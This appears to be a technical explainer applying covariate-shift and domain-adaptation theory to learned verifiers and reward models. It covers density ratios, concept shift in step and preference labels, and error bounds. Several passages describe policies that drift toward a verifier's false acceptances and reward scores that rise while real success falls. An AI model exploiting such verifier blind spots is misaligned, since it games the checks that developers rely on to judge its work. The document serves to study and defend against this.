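# Covariate shift and domain adaptation theory applied to learned verifiers

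## Learned verifiers, drifting policies and covariate shift

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether another model's output is correct. Verifiers are useful when there is no answer key. A language model can write a hundred solutions to a maths problem, or a hundred patches for a software bug, and the verifier picks which ones to keep. Developers also use verifiers' scores to train the models that write the solutions. In both uses, the verifier learned from examples that a particular model produced at a particular time. When that model changes, the verifier has to judge solutions unlike the ones it learned from, and its measured accuracy may no longer hold.

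Statisticians developed a theory of this situation well before language models, under the names *covariate shift* and *domain adaptation*. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Domain adaptation is the wider problem of adapting a model trained on one kind of data to another.

### The policy, the verifier and its two errors

The model that produces solutions is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a probability distribution π(y | x) over the possible solutions y to each problem x, so the same network at a different sampling temperature is, strictly speaking, a different policy.

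The usual method for training a verifier goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Working on grade-school maths, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a generator, sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. *V-STaR* (2024) writes such a training set as triples of a problem, a sampled solution and a binary label.

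All the solutions in a set like this come from one generator, which may shape what the verifier learns. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier with a large generator did much better than a large verifier with a small generator. They suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to separate one generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Such heuristics may not work on another generator's solutions. The labels also depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct.

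Newer verifiers are used on harder material. The one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) judges whole mathematical proofs, and its developers improved it by automatically labelling increasingly hard-to-verify proofs. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to write tests that are used to accept or reject a patch. A *reward model* is closely related to a verifier, but it learns from people's preferences between two responses instead of from correct and incorrect labels. Much of the work on drift concerns reward models and applies to verifiers with small changes.

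A verifier that has to accept or reject solutions can make a *false acceptance*, where it accepts an incorrect solution, or a *false rejection*, where it rejects a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, defines the false acceptance rate as the probability of acceptance given that the solution is wrong, and the false rejection rate as the probability of rejection given that it is right. Someone who uses the accepted solutions usually cares instead about the share of them that are wrong. This share depends on the policy as well as the verifier, because a policy that rarely succeeds gives the verifier many more chances to accept a wrong solution. Mohsin and colleagues raised the precision of their code verifier (the share of accepted patches that are correct) from 26.8% to 41.7%, but more than half of the accepted patches were still wrong.

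### How the judged solutions change

Further training of the policy is the obvious cause of drift. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers sample outputs from a base model, collect human judgements of them, fit a reward model to the judgements, and then train the base model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Once that last step begins, the policy differs from the base model that produced the reward model's training examples.

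*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a reward model that scores an agent's individual steps and was trained on 10,000 recorded attempts. Within a single training run, the reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's actual success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to the policy moving too far from the distribution on which the reward model was trained.

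*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measured the decay more directly in a model that generates images. The experimenters froze a verifier and tracked the rank correlation between its scores and those of an external panel on the current policy's samples. The correlation dropped sharply as the policy moved away from its starting point. They also refreshed the verifier every 2,000 training steps, using new samples it had labelled itself. Each refresh helped only briefly, and the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

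Runs like these mix two effects, because a policy trained on a verifier's scores moves toward the verifier's mistakes in particular. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes how a verifier can agree with a person on ordinary attempts but fail on the very attempts that training pushes the policy toward. A policy can also drift for unrelated reasons, such as fine-tuning on new data, which is less harmful.

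*Best-of-n selection* changes the distribution without any training. The user draws n solutions from the policy and keeps the one with the highest verifier score, so the solutions that reach the user are no longer typical of the policy. Cobbe and colleagues normally drew 100 candidates. With their smaller model, results improved up to about 400 candidates and then began to decline, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier.

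A team may also replace the generator outright, for example by upgrading to a stronger model while keeping its old verifier. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that wrong solutions from strong generators are much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B, as verifier, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves halfway through. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the wrong solution reads well.

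Zhou and colleagues showed that a fixed judge can have very different error rates on different generators. They used general language models prompted to act as verifiers, so their result does not involve a shift away from a verifier's own training policy. Mohsin and colleagues did train their verifier on known errors, and tested it on a frozen bank of patches that included wrong repairs from several generators. It rejected 87.4% of the wrong repairs, against 73.0% for an earlier version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The two versions are comparable because they were tested on the same patches, but the 87.4% holds for that mix of mistakes, and a later policy could make a different mix.

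According to Gupta and Joshi, almost all published verifier error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a verifier used during training is applied to outputs that keep shifting. They suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate how often a policy finds false acceptances it can exploit, but add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

### Source, target and density ratio

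The *source policy*, π_S, is the one whose outputs trained the verifier. The *target policy*, π_T, is the one whose outputs it now judges. The verifier's input is a pair (x, y), a problem together with a solution, and statisticians call such an input a covariate. Let z be the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Each policy then induces a distribution over labelled pairs:

P_S(x, y, z) = P(x) · π_S(y | x) · P(z | x, y)

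P_T(x, y, z) = P(x) · π_T(y | x) · P(z | x, y)

Only the middle factor differs. This is covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs has changed while the probability of each label given the input has stayed the same. Whether a given solution to a problem is correct doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

The two lines also assume that the problems stay the same. If they change, P(x) changes too, and this is still covariate shift because x is part of the input. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so a harder set of problems could make a verifier reject more correct answers even if the policy stayed the same.

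The covariate shift framework comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which considered sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from the one in the whole population. Shimodaira proposed weighting each observation when fitting a model, which helps in large samples if the model has the wrong form but not if it has the right one. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals that may treat patients of different ages and backgrounds while the relation between symptoms and disease is the same in both. Similarly, two policies may give a verifier different distributions of outputs to judge while the relation between an output and its correctness stays the same.

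*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explicitly treats the decay of a reward model during training as covariate shift under *misspecification*. Misspecification means that no model in the class being trained matches the true labelling rule everywhere. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) likewise distinguishes the distribution used to train the reward model from the one the policy induces. In its error bound, the distance between the two distributions multiplies the reward model's error.

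Shimodaira's weight is the *density ratio*, also called the importance weight: the probability of an output under the target policy divided by its probability under the source policy. For labelled pairs it simplifies, because the factors P(x) and P(z | x, y) appear above and below the line and cancel:

w(x, y) = P_T(x, y, z) / P_S(x, y, z) = π_T(y | x) / π_S(y | x)

A ratio of 3 means the target policy produces this output three times as often as the source policy. The ratio always averages 1 over the source policy's outputs, so if it is above 1 for some outputs, it must be below 1 for others. It is defined only where the source policy gives the output nonzero probability.

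Survey statisticians usually have to estimate this ratio from data. But a language model can compute the probability that it would write any given text, so in principle anyone with access to both policies can compute the ratio for each solution without any labels.

### An example with four kinds of solution

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose every solution is one of four kinds. Kinds B and C correspond to the surface errors and the well-concealed errors that Zhou and colleagues describe. Kind D consists of correct solutions that a verifier may mistrust because its training data contained few like them.

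| Kind of solution | Share, source policy | Share, target policy | Verifier's error rate | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine and correct | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| B: plainly wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| C: subtly wrong | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 10 |
| D: correct by an unusual method | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

An error on A or D is a false rejection, and an error on B or C is a false acceptance. The target policy gets 70% of its solutions right, against 58% for the source policy. It avoids most of the source policy's plain mistakes, and its remaining mistakes are mostly subtle.

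The verifier's overall error is its error rate on each kind, weighted by how often that kind occurs:

Source: 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.054

Target: 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.164

Error triples from 5.4% to 16.4%, although the verifier is the same in both lines. Kind C accounts for 10.8 percentage points of the 11-point increase.

The results are even worse among accepted solutions. Under the source policy, the verifier accepts 56.6% of all solutions, and 3.5% of those it accepts are wrong (2.0% of all solutions). Under the target policy, it accepts 78.0%, and 15.6% of those are wrong (12.2% of all solutions). A user who keeps only accepted solutions therefore gets 96.5% correct from the weaker policy and 84.4% from the stronger one. The shares were chosen to produce this reversal, and the effect can be smaller in real cases.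 When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions to moderately difficult maths problems, Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B only shrank, from 10.3 points to 2.5.

The false acceptance rate rises from 4.8% to 40.7%, while the false rejection rate barely changes, from 5.9% to 6.0%. A team that only checked whether the verifier still accepted correct solutions would miss the rise in false acceptances.

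Selection by the verifier changes the mix of wrong solutions even if the policy never changes. Kind C makes up one in 21 of the source policy's wrong solutions, but three in five of the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The example assumes that the verifier's error rate on subtle mistakes stays at 0.60 when the policy changes. A fixed verifier gives the same verdict on a given output whichever policy wrote it, but a *kind* contains many different outputs, and its error rate stays the same only if the target policy's subtle mistakes are, on the whole, no more convincing than the source policy's. This is plausible if the policy drifted for reasons unrelated to the verifier, but much less so if it was trained on the verifier's scores.

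In the example all four error rates are known. Someone with a real verifier has labelled solutions from the source policy, a new policy, and perhaps a small budget for new labels. The questions then come in roughly this order:

1. Does the same labelling rule still apply, so that the change really is covariate shift?
2. How far has the target policy moved, and how large could the verifier's error be at that distance?
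3. Does the target policy produce outputs that the training data never covered?
4. If density ratios are unusable, can some other measure of distance between the two distributions bound the error, or can a different representation of the solutions bring them closer together?
5. Would retraining the verifier on the old labels, with weights, improve it?
6. How many of the new policy's outputs need fresh labels, and which ones?
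7. Does the policy train on the verifier's scores, or does selection favour whatever the verifier scores highly?
8. If no assumption about the target policy is safe, is there a verifier whose guarantee holds for any solution at all?

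## Checking that the labelling rule has stayed the same

The covariate shift assumption looks safe for a verifier that judges complete solutions, because a solution's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) build this into their formal model in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A perfect verifier, h*, labels every solution, and a solution counts as correct only if h* accepts every step. h* stays the same whatever distribution the solutions come from.

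Real teams don't have h*. They have a cheaper label that stands in for it, and some of these stand-ins depend on the policy.

In *label shift*, the proportions of correct and incorrect solutions change, while the distribution of solutions within each group stays the same. In *concept shift*, the probability of a label given the input changes. The example with four kinds of solution is not label shift, because the share of correct solutions rises from 58% to 70% but the distribution within the wrong ones also changes, with subtle errors growing from 5% to 67% of them. Concept shift is more damaging for a verifier than label shift, because the stored labels are then wrong for the new policy. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) excludes concept shift from its definition of domain adaptation, in which the inputs change and the task stays the same. For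 example, a spam filter has the same task in two people's mailboxes even though they receive different mail, but it has a new task if it must start catching hoaxes, even in the old mailbox.

### Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

Many maths verifiers, including Cobbe and colleagues', learn from final-answer labels. A program assigns each label by comparing the solution's answer with a reference answer. The label is therefore a fixed function of the problem and the solution, so the covariate shift assumption holds exactly. But users often want to know whether the reasoning is valid, and the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning differs between policies.

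In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 32 problems that their baseline model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by valid reasoning. They gave the problems to four stronger models. The reasoning was invalid in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

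Suppose a verifier had learned the final-answer labels perfectly, so that it accepted a solution exactly when its final answer was correct. Its accuracy against those labels would be 100% for both GPT-5 and o4-mini, but on these problems 86% of the solutions it accepted from GPT-5 would be valid, compared with only 52% from o4-mini. The counts are small. Mang and colleagues also picked the problems because they invite this failure, so invalid solutions with correct answers are probably less common on ordinary problems.

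In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check correct answers step by step. On problems from the AIME, a hard school competition, general-purpose Llama models reached a much higher share of their correct answers through invalid reasoning than Qwen models specialised in mathematics did. Even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did better than the Llama model with 70 billion, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. The share also rose with problem difficulty.

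Selection can change the share of right answers that have faulty reasoning, even when the policy stays the same. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that this share was about 8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 30% on problems where a majority vote over the samples failed and a single sample reached the right answer.

A change in the labelling instructions can also change the labelling rule. When Mang and colleagues trained a policy against problem-specific marking criteria instead of final answers, solutions that jump to the right answer without a derivation fell from 175 to 50, but errors that happen not to affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. They count such errors as invalid reasoning, whereas Wang and colleagues let their annotators disregard minor errors. A team that used the stricter standard for its old labels and the looser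 one for its new labels would create concept shift even if the policy stayed the same.

### Step labels that depend on who finishes the solution

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so developers often estimate the labels by sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer continues the solution from that step several times (eight, for the training data), and a program checks each final answer. The *soft* label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses the same rule for hard labels but reduces the computation by using binary search to find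 the first error.

Let q_π(x, p) be the probability that policy π reaches the right answer to problem x when it continues from the partial solution, or *prefix*, p. A soft label estimates q_π, so its definition depends on π. If the policy changes, the probability of a label given the same problem and prefix changes, which is concept shift.

If the old policy finishes a prefix correctly 30% of the time and the new policy 80% of the time, then with a threshold of one half the exact label changes from 0 to 1, even though the prefix is the same. With only eight continuations, the label is random, and its distribution depends heavily on the labelling rule. The table also includes a harder prefix, which the old policy finishes correctly 2% of the time and the new policy 30%.

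| Success rate, old → new policy | Rule for a positive label | Chance of a positive label, old policy | Chance of a positive label, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 80% | At least 5 of 8 succeed | 5.8% | 94.4% |
| 30% → 80% | Any of 8 succeeds | 94.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% → 30% | At least 5 of 8 succeed | Under 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 2% → 30% | Any of 8 succeeds | 14.9% | 94.2% |

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried a range of thresholds in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their verifiers got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend labelling a prefix correct if any completion from it succeeds. That rule nearly removes the flip for the first prefix, but it moves the problem to prefixes from which the old policy almost always failed.

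When a label flips, either the old label or the new one may be wrong. The prefix may be sound but the old policy failed to complete the solution. Or the prefix may contain a slip that the new policy repairs, which makes the new label wrong. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe both errors in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. To measure how much the completer matters, they relabelled human-labelled steps using seven Qwen models as completers. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. They then used a language model as a judge to find continuations that had succeeded only by correcting the step, and counted these as failures. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the F1 scores rose to between 0.68 and 0.73. The narrower range suggests that much of the difference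 between completers came from self-correction.

Shao and colleagues got better agreement on easier, grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate on 160 hand-labelled steps. Accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because the completer had more chances to reach the right answer from a bad step.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions both by sampling and with a language-model judge, and kept only the roughly 40% where the two methods agreed on the location of the error. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, a verifier trained on the sampled labels scored 40.1, one trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5, and one trained on a smaller set of human labels scored 56.5. The order reversed under best-of-8 selection, though the margins were small. A team that evaluated its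 verifier only through best-of-n selection would therefore miss the weakness in its step labels.

The labels' dependence on the completer may or may not be a fault, depending on the verifier's purpose. With a frozen completer, the labelling rule is the same for prefixes from any policy, so the covariate shift assumption holds. But the verifier then learns that completer's chance of success, which *SCAN* (2025) points out is different from the correctness of the step. A search procedure may need the current policy's chance of success instead, in which case the labels have to change with the policy. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* recomputes the labels from the current policy's attempts at every iteration.

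Other designs mix the two. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives steps a correctness label from a judge and a success label from sampling, and only the success label becomes outdated when the policy changes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes an earlier method, Process Advantage Verifiers, that adds the current policy's success rate to the progress a separate reference policy makes from one step to the next, so a change in either policy can alter the label.

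An outdated step label can still be useful as a training reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that rewarding a step by its *advantage*, which is how much the step changes a policy's chance of success, leads to the same optimal policy as the original task, whichever policy is used to estimate the advantage. Rewarding the raw chance of success can lead to a worse policy.

A verifier can become less useful after policy training for reasons other than concept shift. Before reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues' step verifier beat a simple majority vote on 500 MATH problems, by 37.3% to 35.1%. After they trained the policy on step scores, the verifier lost by 41.1% to 42.3%. Outdated step labels could explain this change, but they would not explain why a verifier trained on final-answer labels, which involve no completer, also went from a lead of 1.3 points to a deficit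 of 1.0. Shao and colleagues suggest that the original verifiers were too weak for the improved policy, which would account for both results.

### Preference labels

The preference labels that train a reward model depend on the rater as well as the two responses. Suppose 70% of one year's raters prefer the shorter of two answers, and 40% of the next year's raters do. The probability that the shorter answer is labelled as better falls from 0.7 to 0.4, though no individual has changed their mind. If the developers record each rater's group and include it in the input, the change becomes covariate shift, as long as each group's preferences stay the same over time.

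A new policy also produces new pairs to compare. This doesn't change the labelling rule if the input is the whole pair, because a new pair is just a new input. It does cause concept shift if the developers use each comparison to label a single response "won" or "lost". In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, a response with score r beats one with score s with probability 1 / (1 + e^(s − r)). A response with score 1 beats opponents with score 0 in 73% of comparisons, but beats opponents with score 2 in only 27%. So as the policy improves, the same response can go from usually winning to usually losing. Fitting the difference between the two scores avoids this, provided the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices well.

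### Verifiers that see only part of the solution

Some verifiers read a summary, a truncated text or a compressed numerical representation instead of the full solution. Call what the verifier sees v. The probability that the solution is correct, given v, is an average over all the full solutions that look the same to the verifier:

P(z | v) = Σ P(z | x, y) · P(x, y | v)

Only the second factor inside the sum depends on the policy, so when the policy changes, P(z | v) can shift even though the label given the full text stays the same.

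In the running example, suppose the verifier reads a summary in which kind A (routine and correct) and kind C (subtly wrong) look identical. Under the source policy, 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.02) = 96% of the solutions that look like this are correct. Under the target policy, 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 75% are. A verifier that accepts all of them, which is sensible on the source data, is wrong on 4% of them under the source policy and 25% under the target policy.

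Density ratios computed on the summaries would greatly underestimate the rate of false acceptances. The merged kind has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.52 = 1.54. Weighting the old false acceptances by this ratio predicts that they will make up 0.02 × 1.54 = 3.1% of all solutions, when the true figure is 20%. The ratio for kind C computed on the full text is 10, which gives the correct figure of 0.02 × 10 = 20%. A team whose verifier sees only part of a solution can therefore still use density ratios, but should compute them on the full text. A neural network's internal representation is also a partial view of the solution, so methods that match representations across policies carry the same risk.

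The earlier cases fit this pattern. A final answer shows only a small part of a solution, and Mang and colleagues found that the share of right answers with valid reasoning ranged from 86% down to 52%. With sampled step labels, the missing information is which completer was used, and with preference labels, it is which rater gave the label.

### A relabelling test

To test the assumption, a team can apply one labelling procedure to a sample of old outputs and a sample of new ones. The instructions, the judge or raters, the completer and the threshold should be the same for both samples, and the labeller shouldn't know which policy wrote each output.

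The first check compares the fresh labels on the old outputs with the labels stored when the verifier was trained. If they disagree more often than two runs of the same procedure do, the labelling rule has changed since training. This can happen with any type of label, including labels for complete solutions.

The second comparison is between the two policies on matched inputs, and what counts as a match depends on the label:

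| Type of label | What to compare | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Right answers to the same problems from both policies, checked for valid reasoning | A right answer is now stronger or weaker evidence of valid reasoning |
| Sampled step label | The same prefixes, finished by each policy | The label depends on the completer |
| Preference | The same pairs, shown to the old and new raters | The raters judge differently |
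| Any label, with a partial view | Outputs that look the same to the verifier, judged on the full text | The part the verifier cannot see matters |

Xie and colleagues' experiment with seven completers is a test of the second type. The match is exact for prefixes and pairs but can be approximate for partial views, where the team can, for example, group outputs on the same problems that received similar verifier scores. The number of labels needed depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect, and calculating it belongs with testing the verifier on fresh labels.

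Even a fixed judge can hide a real difference between two policies, or create a false one, if it misses more errors in one policy's outputs than in the other's. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models did poorly at spotting invalid reasoning behind right answers. If the new policy is stronger, the judge is more likely to hide a difference than to create one, since Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators make errors that are harder to catch. Mang and colleagues took the sensible precaution of comparing the decisions of their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with experts' annotations, which gave an F1 score of 0.90, and checking that it did not favour their newly trained policy over the baseline.

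### What a failed test rules out

If the labelling rule has changed, P(z | x, y) no longer cancels out of the density ratio, and the correct weight for a labelled example includes a second factor, P_T(z | x, y) / P_S(z | x, y). For the prefix whose success rate rose from 30% to 80%, this factor is 2.7 for a success and 0.29 for a failure. It cannot be computed from the probabilities that the two policies assign to the prefix. Reweighting the old labels by the policies' density ratio therefore cannot estimate or bound the verifier's error on the new policy, and retraining with those weights only fits the verifier more closely to the outdated rule on the outputs that the new policy favours.

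If the labelling rule changes, domain-divergence bounds still hold but may be too loose to be useful. When the old and new rules give an input opposite labels, any verifier is wrong about it under one of them. If such inputs make up 10% of both policies' outputs, the best joint error λ is at least 10%, however similar the two distributions are. Measuring λ requires labelled outputs from the new policy, and most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

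When covariate shift fails, the team can still search for outputs that the training data never covered, because the search needs no labels. It can also test on fresh labels from the new policy, if they follow the current rule. Relabelling the old outputs by that rule restores covariate shift, so methods that use density ratios work again. If the only problem is that the ratios use a partial view of the text, the team can keep the old labels but needs to compute the ratios on the full text. If final answers have become weaker evidence of valid reasoning, the old labels still support conclusions about final answers, but the team needs labels for the reasoning itself to draw conclusions about it.

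Adapting a verifier can still be hard when a test finds no change in the labelling rule. Redko and colleagues list several impossibility results for learning from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and these apply even when covariate shift holds.

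## Measuring the drift and bounding the verifier's error with density ratios

If the relabelling test finds no change in the labelling rule, the two policies differ only in how often they produce each output. Let e(x, y) be 1 if the verifier judges an output wrongly and 0 if it judges it correctly. Its error under the source policy, ε_S, is the average of e over that policy's outputs, E_S[e], and its error under the target policy is ε_T = E_T[e]. The density ratio w turns one average into the other:

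ε_T = Σ P_T(x, y) · e(x, y) = Σ P_S(x, y) · w(x, y) · e(x, y) = E_S[w · e]

Labels on the old policy's outputs are therefore enough, in principle, to find the verifier's error on the new policy. But a few outputs with very large ratios can dominate the average, so a team needs to know how uneven the ratios are.

### Four measures of drift

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. It is 0 when the policies are identical and 1 when they have no outputs in common. In the example with four kinds of solution, it is ½ × (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.02) = 0.30.

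The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of log w over the target policy's outputs. It has no upper limit and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the example it is 0.45 nats.

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the variance of w under the source policy. Because w averages 1 there, the variance equals the second moment, E_S[w²], minus 1. The second moment in the example is 2.87, so χ² is 1.87.

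The *effective sample size* converts this unevenness into a number of labels. *PipelineRL* (2025) describes it as the number of samples from the current policy that would perform as well as the weighted samples from the old one. For n labels it is about n / E_S[w²], so 1,000 labels in the example have an effective sample size of about 348. For a particular set of weights, the usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw².

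One of these measures can be small while another is large. Suppose the target policy produces some kind of output 1% of the time and the source policy produces it once in a million, a ratio of 10,000. These outputs add only 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 100 to the second moment. A small χ² guarantees a small KL divergence, which in turn guarantees a small total variation (at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality), but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

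The second moment under the source policy is also the plain average of w under the target policy:

E_S[w²] = Σ P_S · (P_T / P_S)² = Σ P_T · (P_T / P_S) = E_T[w]

A team can therefore estimate the second moment without any labels by sampling from the new policy and averaging the ratios. This works much better than averaging the squared ratios of outputs from the old policy, because outputs with large ratios are common under the new policy and rare under the old one. In the example, kind C (subtly wrong) contributes 2.0 of the 2.87. A sample of 100 outputs from the old policy has a 13% chance of containing no C, in which case the effective sample size is estimated at about 75 instead of 35, whereas 100 outputs from the new policy contain about 20 of kind C. The standard error of the estimated second moment is 1.39 with 100 outputs from the old policy and 0.36 with 100 from the new one.

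### Ratios for whole solutions

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a solution given the tokens before it, and the probability of the solution is the product. The log ratio is therefore a sum over tokens:

log w(x, y) = Σ_t [log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Ackermann and colleagues obtain the importance weights for a reward model in this way. They point out that a language model with the standard softmax output layer gives every text a nonzero probability, so the ratio is always defined (though it may be useless for outputs that the old policy almost never produced).

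The log-probabilities are exact only for the software and settings that produced them. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the program that samples from a model and the program that trains it can give the same token different probabilities, even with identical weights. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, also changes the distribution, and converting text back into tokens can change the token sequence. A consistent error of 0.001 nats per token changes the ratio by a factor of 1.6 over 500 tokens. It is safest to store the original tokens and score both policies with the same software, adjusting for each policy's sampling settings.

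Real differences between the policies add up in the same way. Suppose the KL divergence averages 0.02 nats per token, meaning that the new policy gives its own tokens about 2% more probability than the old policy does. Over 500 tokens, the divergence adds up to 10 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a weighted average needs roughly e^KL samples to be accurate, which is about 22,000 in this example. For a reward model trained on pairs, the ratios for the two responses are multiplied together, so two responses of this length give 20 nats.

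More exactly, if the number of samples is e^(KL + t), the theorem bounds the expected absolute error of the estimate of ε_T by

√ε_T · (e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P_T(log w > KL + t/2))

With only e^(KL − t) samples, the average weight will probably fall well below its expected value of 1. Both halves of the theorem are informative only if log w is usually close to its mean. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also notes that the theorems are more precise than the simple threshold in the original abstract.

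At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the spread of log w has a large effect on the sample size. If log w is normally distributed, its variance must be twice the KL divergence, because w averages 1 under the source policy. Its standard deviation is then √20, or about 4.5 nats, so a shift of one standard deviation in either direction changes the sample size from 22,000 to 250 or 1.9 million. The 22,000 figure is therefore a rough guide.

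The second moment gives a far more pessimistic estimate. For normal log ratios it is e^(2·KL), or about 485 million here. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar example in which the source is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 samples, but the second moment is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million. The second moment determines the average squared error, which extremely rare samples can dominate, while the KL divergence is a better guide to the error in a typical sample. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a different effective sample size, n / e^KL, with the KL divergence calculated from the weights. This gives the 1,000 labels in the four-kinds example an effective sample size of about 635 instead of 348.

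For long solutions, the KL divergence is also much easier to measure than the second moment. If the log ratios are normal and the drift is 10 nats, 1,000 solutions from the target policy give the KL divergence to within about 0.14 nats. The same sample is no use for estimating the second moment, which depends mostly on log ratios so large that only about one solution in 250,000 has one. An estimate of the second moment from long solutions will almost certainly be too low, even when the solutions come from the target policy.

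If the log ratios are again assumed to be normal, the total drift must stay below about 0.35 nats to keep the effective sample size above half the number of labels. That is 0.0007 nats per token for a 500-token solution. Training can pass this point quickly even for single tokens. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the Countdown number puzzle, using samples from a copy frozen at the initial weights. The effective sample size of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11, three steps earlier than predicted under a normal distribution, and importance weighting stopped tracking ordinary training at the same step. The problem is worse for a whole response because the variance of the weight grows exponentially with length (*VESPO*, 2026). Reweighting old labels with density ratios is therefore most useful when outputs are short or the policy has barely changed.

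### Three bounds on the target error

A bound needs less information than a weighted estimate. It uses the source error and a single number describing the drift. The source error should come from labelled outputs that the verifier did not train on.

The total variation bound starts from the difference between the two errors, Σ (P_T − P_S) · e. This sum is largest when the verifier is wrong on every output that has become more common and right on every output that has become rarer. Its value is then the total variation, so

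ε_T ≤ ε_S + TV = 0.054 + 0.30 = 0.354

For the largest-ratio bound, replace each w in E_S[w · e] by its maximum:

ε_T ≤ w_max · ε_S = 10 × 0.054 = 0.54

The third bound uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Since e is 0 or 1, e² = e, and

ε_T ≤ √(E_S[w²] · ε_S) = √(2.87 × 0.054) = 0.394

The true target error is 0.164, so all three bounds hold, but they are loose because they must cover the worst arrangement of errors. In the example, the verifier makes relatively few errors on kind A, whose share also grows.

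The Cauchy–Schwarz bound has an odd defect. With no drift at all, the second moment is 1 and the bound gives √0.054 = 0.232, over four times the actual error. Applying the inequality to w − 1 instead fixes this:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + √(χ² · ε_S · (1 − ε_S)) = 0.054 + 0.309 = 0.363

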